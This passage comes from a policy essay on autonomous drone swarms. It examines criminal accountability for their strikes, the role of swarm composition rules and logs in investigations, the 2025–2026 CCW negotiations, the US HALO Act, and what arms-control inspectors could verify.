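A swarm worsens at least three of these difficulties. It is less predictable because its drones influence each other. Someone must also decide how the drones share information and replace losses, so more people shape each attack. An investigator may need the records of all ten drones to explain what one of them did.

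Some military lawyers reply that there is no gap in responsibility, because commanders answer for every weapon and tactic their forces use. Miller, a US Army lawyer, made this case in *Command Responsibility* (2021), arguing that a commander must understand a weapon's limits, restrict where and when it operates, and be able to investigate if it does something unexpected. If jamming is likely, the commander must also decide beforehand whether the weapon may continue without supervision. A commander who neglects these duties could face prosecution.

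Miller accepted that a commander would not be guilty if a weapon did something nobody could have foreseen, but he denied that this was a loophole. If a satellite-guided bomb goes astray because of an unexpected fault, the deaths are tragic but probably not a violation. The commander must then investigate. If she keeps using the bombs without doing so, she may be criminally liable for what follows, because Miller considered a failure unforeseeable only the first time it happens.

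That argument is weaker for a swarm. If each of ten drones has a different role, losses could leave any of 1,022 smaller groups, and testers will not have flown them all. A commander who knows how one group failed may not foresee a different failure in another. A software update can also create new faults. The commander could still foresee that something might go wrong, but a criminal court may need to know whether she foresaw the kind of harm that occurred.

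The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller challenged the idea of an accountability gap by comparing autonomous weapons' mistakes with human mistakes in targeting. He expects the weapons to be more accurate, partly because they lack human biases and negative emotions. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) replies to him and describes the gap as the difficulty of holding people criminally responsible for war crimes when they have little or no control over a weapon's targeting.

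Both sides agree that a commander who deliberately uses a swarm against civilians is guilty and that a machine cannot take the blame for her. They disagree about whether it is enough for someone to have a duty to prevent and investigate mistakes, or whether a court must also be able to convict someone for the harm. They also disagree about blameless accidents. Miller sees these as a normal part of war, while critics fear that autonomous weapons will make them more common and harder to distinguish from carelessness.

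Miller is right that commanders keep their duties and that many deaths in war lead to no conviction, even without autonomous weapons. But he is too quick to infer a commander's criminal guilt from her duties. Command responsibility requires a subordinate's crime, and the Rome Statute may not cover the commander's own recklessness. The gap is therefore real but narrower than the term suggests, since it concerns criminal guilt for reckless, careless or unforeseen harm. Countries could close part of it by making reckless or negligent use of these weapons a crime under their own laws.

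### How the composition rule affects an investigation

In the Lieber Institute's *Whose Decision Was It?* (2026), Burak Oktenli, who studies the governance of autonomous systems, argued that designers can make responsibility hard to find long before a swarm flies. He pointed to the composition rule, which sets how the drones' readings or votes are combined and determines whether and when an attack needs a human decision. If the design never required a human decision, a commander cannot find one afterwards.

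Oktenli described three patterns. Each would give an investigator a different picture of the bus strike.

**Every drone's threshold must be met.** Suppose the swarm may attack a vehicle only if all ten drones are at least 80% sure that it is military. If they hit the bus, all ten were wrong, so the investigator would look first for a fault in their shared software or for false information that reached them all. The records could include each drone's score and who chose 80%. Oktenli considers this pattern relatively easy to trace, but his example is small Ukrainian drone teams whose human confirmations were explicit and recorded. Ten software scores include no human confirmation, so requiring every drone to agree may prevent some mistakes but doesn't show that a person decided to attack.

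**Enough drones must succeed.** Suppose the mission counts as a success if six of the ten drones hit a target. The mission report can then show six destroyed trucks and a good result even though one drone destroyed the bus. The investigator could establish who accepted six hits as enough and who defined the targets. To explain why a drone hit the bus, he would also need to know how the drones divided the vehicles among themselves. Perhaps the enemy shot down drone 3, drone 7 took over its target truck, and the bus drove into the place where the truck had been. Drone 7's record might show only an assigned position and an attack. Oktenli therefore wants the record to cover the behaviour of the whole group.

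**One lead drone decides.** If the leader chose the bus and the others attacked it, the investigator can start by finding out who set the leader's instructions and whether that person understood what the followers would do. But an enemy who feeds the lead drone false information misdirects the whole group, so the choice may reflect that information more than bad instructions. If the swarm replaced its leader during the flight, the investigator must also establish which leader chose the bus.

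These patterns are more convincing as designs than as descriptions of the war. Oktenli finds the leader pattern in Russian long-range strikes, although Militarnyi's analysis suggests that most Russian attack drones follow assigned routes. Oktenli says only that Ukraine is moving towards the pattern that depends on enough drones succeeding.

His argument also puts too much weight on the composition rule. In all three versions of the bus strike, the most important evidence is the report that nobody followed up, which is at headquarters, not in the drones. The rule affects how well an investigator can reconstruct what happened after launch, but people still decided to launch, chose the road and instructed the drones to continue without a link. Oktenli is most persuasive about attacks in which people did those things reasonably well and the harm came from how the drones combined their information.

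### Hiding command from the enemy and from a court

Measures that hide which drone leads, where the commanders are or which state ordered an attack can also hide these facts from investigators. For example, if the follower drones hold no data identifying the leader, neither an enemy nor a prosecutor can identify it from a captured follower's memory.

Attack drones usually destroy themselves, so a record kept only on board may be lost in the explosion. Transmitting it first would preserve it, but the transmissions could help the enemy locate the swarm or its operator. A drone that erases its memory when it lands in enemy territory also helps keep the enemy from finding its commander, but it destroys evidence whether or not the commander did anything wrong.

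Hiding which state is behind a swarm is worse for accountability than hiding which drone leads it. If nobody can connect the drones to a government, the victims cannot hold any state responsible, however clear the violation.

An army can store many of the most useful records before take-off, without any transmission from the drones. These include the order, the map, the settings, the warning about the buses and the name of the person who approved the launch. The army could give a copy to an office outside the unit's chain of command, so that a commander under investigation does not control the evidence.

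Outside investigators would still depend on the state for access to its records. Bo and colleagues note that they generally need its cooperation unless the UN Security Council has issued a binding decision. Armies mostly investigate themselves, and critics say these inquiries often rely on poor records and favour military sources over civilian ones. A state can easily use the secrecy that protects soldiers during an attack as an excuse never to release the records.

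### Tamper-evident records and false inputs

Oktenli wants every autonomous weapon to keep a tamper-evident record, one that reveals later changes. A common method adds to each entry a short code calculated from the previous entry. If someone changes what a drone recorded at 14:05, the codes no longer match from that point on. A copy of the latest code should be stored elsewhere, because otherwise someone could delete the last few minutes of the record without causing a mismatch.

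Such a record could show whether the drones' sensors agreed about the bus, how much confidence the software assigned to its assessment, what influenced that assessment and whether it changed before the attack. An investigator could use this to judge whether the people who set the limits had acted reasonably. Britain has argued that automatic recording might even improve accountability.

But a record can be complete and unaltered and still be wrong. If the drones repeat one another's mistake about the bus, the log will contain every false confirmation. Oktenli warns that an enemy could cause similar errors deliberately by slowly distorting a swarm's information over several weeks, and the log would look orderly throughout. Investigators would need independent evidence, such as satellite pictures or witnesses, to detect the deception. Armies would have to check their data before an attack as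 well as their logs afterwards.

A log may also record what a system did but not why. With machine-learning software, an investigator can see the image that went in and the label "truck" that came out, but may have no clear account of how the software chose that label. Miller considers understandable AI essential for this reason. If investigators cannot explain an unexpected attack, he thinks commanders will probably have to restrict the weapon severely or stop using it.

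There is little practical evidence that such records would work in a swarm. *BLADE-SWARM Governance Node* (2026), a project whose code repository is on Oktenli's website, combines tamper-evident records with rules for group approval and safe stopping. It includes a simulator and formal models but no reported tests in the field, on live radio links or with real hardware.

In an essay for the Modern War Institute, Oktenli proposed a more direct remedy, a mechanism outside the AI that would abort a high-stakes strike unless it received authorization in time. Without this check, he wrote, the commander "owns the consequence but never owned the decision". The mechanism would give investigators a clear human decision to examine, but it would also let an enemy stop the attack by jamming the link.

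### Reviewing a swarm before it flies

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Oktenli wants these reviews to include the composition rule. Before a swarm flies, the reviewer should be able to say where a human makes a judgement in each mode of operation.

For a swarm designed to survive the loss of command, reviewers would need to examine normal flight and also ask who makes decisions once the link fails, the swarm splits or a new drone takes the lead. They would also have to test the drones together, because the harm from separate strikes adds up. In the bus case, a good review might have approved the swarm for empty roads and required a working link on any road that civilians use.

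Reviews have serious limits. The duty to conduct them binds only parties to the Protocol, which the United States has not ratified. There are few if any agreed standards for conducting a review, and a state doesn't have to publish the result. If a state skips the review, another state is unlikely to bring a claim unless the weapon later causes harm. Bo and colleagues add that systems that keep learning may need frequent or continuous reviews. An army that can retrain its software within a day may be tempted to treat each change as too small to require a new review.

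A review can still help a court years later. Its conclusions may go into the weapon's manual, which sets out where commanders can lawfully use the weapon. If the manual required a working link on roads with civilian traffic and the commander launched without one, a prosecutor would have evidence that she knew the risk. If the manual did not cover lost links, investigators would have reason to question the people who approved the weapon.

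Boulanin and Bo (2023), in the SIPRI study *Three lessons on the regulation of autonomous weapons systems*, argued that how the law assigns responsibility can also help to identify limits on the weapons themselves. One limit they identified is that a state should not use an autonomous weapon if it would be unable to trace unlawful conduct back to people. A swarm without a leader could pass that test if its owner kept good records of who launched it and on what terms, but without any record of those decisions it would fail, however well it protected its commanders from the enemy.

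## What arms control could limit, and what it could verify

A state can decide never to use a swarm whose actions it cannot trace to people, but its enemies don't have to do the same, and it may change its mind during a war. Arms control tries to bind both sides. States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with five protocols on particular kinds of weapon. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule.

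From 2024 to 2026 the parties' Group of Governmental Experts spent 30 days of formal meetings drafting "elements of an instrument", a phrase that left open whether the result would be a treaty or something weaker.

### The December 2025 draft

The *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, was the working draft of the GGE on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). It covered any weapon that could identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks, even if a person had set the target parameters beforehand. A swarm that finds and attacks vehicles on its own within limits set before launch would therefore be covered.

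The draft prohibited using such weapons where their effects could not be "anticipated and limited". Most of its other controls were things that states "should" do, such as operating the weapons under "a responsible chain of command and control", with a human assessing the legal obligations. They should also restrict the scale of an operation, including "the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements".

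A separate clause on accountability used "must" and referred to a chain of human command. At the March 2026 session, Stop Killer Robots insisted in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that such chains "must always be human". A swarm that elects a lead drone does not break this rule, because the lead drone only divides up work that people have authorised. However, the chain can be formally complete even when nobody in it can contact the drones.

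The draft did not expressly require that a commander be able to send a recall order. It asked states to ensure that the weapons could be deactivated in time "and/or" had a mechanism to destroy or deactivate themselves. A swarm with a timer and no radio receiver would satisfy the second condition.

### One drone or the whole swarm

The draft described an autonomous weapon as a combination of "one or more weapons" and other components, so ten linked drones could count as one system. It did not explain how each limit would apply inside such a group.

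| Limit in the December 2025 draft | Does it bind one drone or the group? | Does it hold after the link is lost? |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible chain of command | The group, through the people who approve and launch it | They stay responsible but cannot give new orders |
| Types of targets | Each drone, and so the group | Yes, as far as the recognition software works |
| Duration | Each drone, and the group if all share one end time | Yes, because each drone can carry a clock |
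| Area | Each drone, and so the group | Yes, if the drones know where they are |
| Number of engagements | Unclear | Only if planners divide the total among the drones before launch |
| Deactivation | Each drone | A timer works, but a stop order may not arrive |
| No significant change to mission parameters without a human | Unclear | Yes, but it may stop survivors taking over a lost drone's target |

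The number of attacks that a limit on engagements allows depends on whether it applies to each drone or to the group. Suppose a commander permits six attacks by a swarm of ten drones. If the limit applies to each drone, the swarm could make up to 60 attacks, as long as it carries enough munitions. If it applies to the group and jamming splits the swarm in two, each half can count only its own attacks, so together they could make up to 12.

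Planners could limit a swarm to six attacks by giving six of its drones permission for one attack each. The swarm could not exceed that limit however it split. But if the enemy shot down three of those six drones before they attacked, only three attacks would remain. The surviving drones could not take over the unused permissions without risking exceeding the limit, because a silent drone may have attacked already. A firm limit on the whole swarm therefore makes it somewhat less resistant to decapitation, which gives armed forces a reason to oppose one.

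The rule on mission parameters raises a similar problem. If drone 3 is lost and drone 7 takes over drone 3's assigned truck, drone 7 has a new target but the swarm's list of targets is unchanged. Applying the rule to each drone separately would forbid the reassignment that makes a swarm resilient. It makes more sense to apply the rule to the whole swarm, so that the drones can divide the listed trucks among themselves but cannot add a bus to the list.

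### What the September 2026 version left out

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. That day, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) was still reporting that the two countries might prevent an agreement.

The report now describes an autonomous weapon as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". Earlier drafts required the parts to be functionally integrated. Aurel Sari argued in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the looser wording makes it hard to say in advance what the weapon is. In a network, one sensor may find a target, a second may confirm it and a third machine may attack, and these roles can change with the circumstances. Swarms routinely divide and reassign roles in this way. If ten drones split into groups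 of six and four, it is unclear whether a limit on "the weapon" applies once or twice.

In the last hours of the talks, according to a United Nations transcript, the chair distinguished between a weapon sent against a specific group of targets chosen by the attack's planners, such as one formation of tanks, and a weapon given a category of targets from which it makes its own choice. Only the second clearly fits the description. A swarm that can only attack one chosen formation would therefore seem to fall outside it, even if nobody could recall the drones. If the same swarm could also hunt for tanks by itself, it would probably count, because the chair stressed that what matters is what a system can do.

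한겨레21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in a South Korean news magazine, compared the final report with a draft of 5 June. It found that states had removed:

- the limit on the number of engagements a weapon can carry out autonomously;
- the rule against a weapon substantially changing its targets or mission parameters without human approval;
- the ban on using weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires;
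- the provision against making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot be used lawfully;
- the review of modifications that affect targeting;
- the requirement that states be able to predict, rely on, trace and explain how the weapons work.

The deletion of the rule on mission parameters is less certain than the others. Hours before the adoption, Türkiye's delegate was still explaining how her government understood a paragraph on those parameters, so a weaker version of the rule may have survived. The magazine does not list the limits on target types, duration and area among the deletions.

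Israel objected to the ban on unforeseeable effects, arguing that the law requires attackers to make a reasonable assessment from the information they have and that surprises are common in war. The United States considered the ban redundant because another clause already required lawful use. Austria's delegate found the objections hard to understand because the ban had long been in the text without anyone questioning it.

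States also argued over word order. The June draft called for "human judgement and control", and the final report has "control and human judgement". Pakistan had earlier defined human control as the ability to act on a judgement, for example by starting, changing or stopping an attack. Because "human" now comes after "control", a government with a swarm designed to carry on without its commander could argue that people exercised judgement before launch and that software supplies the control afterwards.

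Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) called the report "significantly watered down" but still a sufficient basis for negotiations. For swarms, the loss of the engagement limit matters most, because the limits that seem to remain are those a drone can apply alone, and none of them caps what the whole group does.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

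Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted the CCW's Review Conference in Geneva to start negotiations on a binding protocol. When the conference opened on 16 November, Russia stalled the talks in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026).

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, described how the proposal shrank on the last night. He writes for Lex International, which wants a treaty, and parts of his account rest on what delegates told him about closed meetings. By Friday afternoon the original plan had become a proposal to negotiate a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain. It then went through these versions:

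1. a protocol;
2. an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, which states would presume to be a protocol;
3. an instrument with binding and non-binding elements;
4. at about two in the morning, an instrument that states would "negotiate" and that would include "prohibitions and restrictions";
5. by half past three, an instrument that states would "elaborate", with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions.

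Russia reportedly rejected the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". On 21 November the parties agreed by consensus to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules, according to an Associated Press report in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The expert group will meet again in 2027 and 2028. Jurist, a legal news service, reported that states will decide whether the text becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework only after drafting it.

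Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could see the glass as half empty. The mandate preserves an agreed text, but it also lets any single party block a binding protocol in 2028, as it could in 2026. In the meantime, the talks place no new limit on any swarm.

### Who wanted binding rules, and why

Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 parties in favour of negotiations in August, and Human Rights Watch reported 70 of the 128 parties (55%) in September. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states during the conference, but that total included states that were only open to a binding instrument.

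Supporters argued that governments wrote the existing laws of war without automated targeting in mind. Austria also feared that each country would interpret the law in its own way, and warned that another round of discussion without a clear aim would settle nothing. Brazil's ambassador said technology was moving faster than diplomacy. Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots believe people can be held accountable for a weapon only if they have meaningful control over it. The International Committee of the Red Cross also called for binding rules and regretted the outcome.

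The United States rejects the term "human control". At the March 2026 session its delegation proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Mako and Al-Thani set out the US reasons in the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). Washington argues that existing law already requires human judgement where it matters, that a fixed standard would hamper its forces against enemies who ignore it, and that commanders and operators remain accountable without one. A system that shoots down drones, for instance, may need less human input than a weapon circling over a city.

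That example is a fair objection to having one rule for every weapon, but a weaker objection to a rule about a particular danger, such as a swarm that chooses people or vehicles to attack for an hour after losing its link. Mako and Al-Thani themselves doubt that flexible judgement lasts through a long, intense campaign. They cite accounts of Israeli operators in Gaza who spent about 20 seconds on each target that software recommended.

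The United States has also become warier of international rules on military AI in general. It supported a UN resolution in 2024 but voted against a similar one the next time, along with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that Washington saw the second resolution as a step towards global governance.

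Russia accepts the term "human control", which the United States rejects. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the transcript of a preparatory meeting in September, Russia's delegate called human control important for complying with the law but said each state should choose its own methods. He saw no convincing case for new restrictions and argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. If each state chooses its own methods, Russia could describe almost any arrangement as human control, including a target area set before launch.

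China told the same meeting that it supported continuing to develop rules for new technologies within the CCW, and that it wanted the next mandate to be acceptable to everyone. It gave no detailed reasons and named no limit it would accept.

Ukraine's support for most of the draft is more surprising, because it uses autonomous drones in combat. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the session on 2 September, its delegate supported reviews of modified weapons as a safeguard against misuse and wanted tests that reproduce the real conditions of use. He also argued that any responsible commander would want a weapon to be predictable and reliable. His main doubt was whether states meant the clause against making or acquiring unlawful weapons to be as absolute as the bans on weapons of mass destruction. Two days later, the group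 dropped several of the provisions he had defended.

### American rules on autonomous weapons

With no treaty expected before 2028, national rules matter more. The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and updated in 2023. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it calls for realistic testing and legal review. Mako and Al-Thani take this to mean that commanders and operators must be able to understand a system, intervene in it and override it when necessary. Operators can't override a swarm that has lost its communications link, so the directive's effect on such a swarm depends on what the Pentagon considers "appropriate".

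Senator Adam Schiff introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, or HALO Act, in the U.S. Senate on 8 June 2026. The bill would require limits on a weapon's operating time, area and targets, which the weapon could not widen without human authorisation. The Pentagon would have to keep records detailed enough for a later review and test for unexpected group behaviour. If it materially changed a weapon's algorithms, the earlier approval would no longer apply.

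The bill's most important clause for swarms would bar drones that lose communications from attacking any target that an authorised operator had not "previously selected". The five drones in Auterion's Maryland test would comply, because the operator had chosen every aim point. A swarm that lost its link and then searched a road for new targets would appear to violate the clause.

However, the clause refers to individual targets and to "general classes or specific types of targets". A lawyer could read this to mean that selecting a class before launch is enough. An operator who chose "tanks" at noon would then have authorised an attack on any tank the swarm found at one o'clock. Congress could rule out that reading by requiring the operator to select each target, or a particular group of targets such as one column.

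Even the stricter reading would not provide a way to recall the drones. If the operator had selected an armoured column before the link failed, the drones could still attack it after a ceasefire began. The bill would require them to stop if they could not stay within their limits, but a ceasefire would not put the attack outside limits on place and time.

The bill also makes one person accountable, the "designated commander", defined as the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the weapon. This makes it easy to identify who must answer for an attack, but that person may be a general who didn't know about the mission. Some supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or other drones would not need the bill's advance reviews, but its rule on lost communications would still apply to them.

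The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, has proposed a different change, extending Directive 3000.09 to software that commands weapons. This would address a weakness in reviewing weapons one at a time. For example, a new version of the software in the Pentagon's Orchestrator challenge could change how a group of drones divides up its targets without changing any of the drones the reviewers approved. The HALO Act covers weapon systems that use AI to recommend or rank targets, so it might not apply to separate command software.

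It is hard to decide how much the CSIS proposal should cover. Sari raised the same concern about the CCW text, under which a sensor might count as part of a weapon merely because it could feed information to one. A workable test would be whether the software can assign a target or start an attack, which would cover an orchestrator but not a weather service.

### Why command software is hard to inspect

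A government can audit its own forces, but under a treaty it must also convince its rivals that it is complying. The December draft had no provision for inspections. It encouraged states to exchange their methods of legal review voluntarily, with exceptions for national security and commercial secrets, and left each state to investigate incidents. Britain valued the exchange as a way to build confidence. Türkiye said it did not accept any duty to share source code or training data.

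Inspectors would find distributed command harder to verify than missiles because it is software. They could confirm that each of 100 drones needs an operator's permission to attack, and the next day the army could install an update that lets the drones attack without permission once they lose their link. The airframes, radios and warheads would look the same.

Test flights would not settle the matter either, because an army could demonstrate a version that flies home when it loses contact and keep another for war. Watching real operations would help only a little. If a swarm carries on after its operator's death, an observer may not know whether the drones are making new decisions together or completing orders they already had.

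Inspectors could in principle check the software itself by calculating a short code, called a hash, from the approved program and comparing it with the hash of the program on each drone. They would not have to check every drone. If one in ten carried a forbidden version, a random sample of 50 would include at least one of them more than 99% of the time. But the result would be valid only for the day of the inspection, since the army could install the forbidden version afterwards. Inspectors would also need to know that the approved program was safe, which means studying code that states do not want to share.

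States have sound military reasons for this secrecy. An enemy who learns that a swarm returns to base after 15 minutes of silence knows how long to jam it. If he learns the composition rule, he knows how many drones he must deceive to prevent or cause an attack. Command concealment is therefore meant to protect much the same information that would reassure a treaty partner.

### What inspectors could check

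Physical limits are easier to verify, although none of them reveals who or what makes the decisions.

| What a treaty might cover | How to check it | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Number of drones and launchers | Declarations, factory visits and counts | Hidden stocks, and whether the drones can act as a swarm |
| Payload | Inspect and weigh the warhead | Whether soldiers will fit another one later |
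| Flight time | Measure the battery or fuel and test the drone | What the drone does while it is in the air |
| Radio receiver | Examine the drone | Whether its software obeys a recall order |
| Conduct in an incident | Wreckage, witnesses and stored records | Anything the state has deleted or refuses to release |
| Composition rule and response to a lost link | Full access to the software on the drones in use | Whether the army changes it afterwards |

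Limits on the number of drones are easiest to verify when the drones are large and expensive. Small drones are harder to count because they are cheap and easy to store, and many use the same parts as civilian models. A limit could still restrain the largest attacks if inspectors counted something harder to hide, such as trucks with dozens of launch tubes. But it would not stop a permitted swarm of ten drones from attacking after a ceasefire.

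Checking a drone for a receiver is useful because a drone without one cannot be recalled, as in the Zaporizhzhia attack. Finding a receiver is much weaker evidence that a drone can be recalled, since its software can ignore the signals it receives.

Investigators could use records to learn how a swarm made its decisions, but only after it had caused harm. On 2 September, Utrecht University's delegate proposed that states keep operational logs good enough to reconstruct how a weapon had functioned. Britain said that "traceable" in this setting usually means that people can follow the data and logic behind a system's output. According to Human Rights Watch, the final report does not mention traceability. If so, investigators would have to rely on the records a state chose to keep, or on captured drones whose code they could read.

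Flight time is the most promising physical limit for a swarm that may outlive its command link. A drone that flies at 20 metres per second and has power for 30 minutes cannot travel more than 36 kilometres, regardless of its software, and cannot still be attacking an hour after a ceasefire. A larger battery would break the limit, but inspectors can find a battery more easily than a changed line of code. A 30-minute limit would barely affect small quadcopters, which rarely fly longer than that. It would rule out weapons that circle for hours in search of a target, such as Israel's Harpy NG, so the armies that own them would lose the most by agreeing to it.
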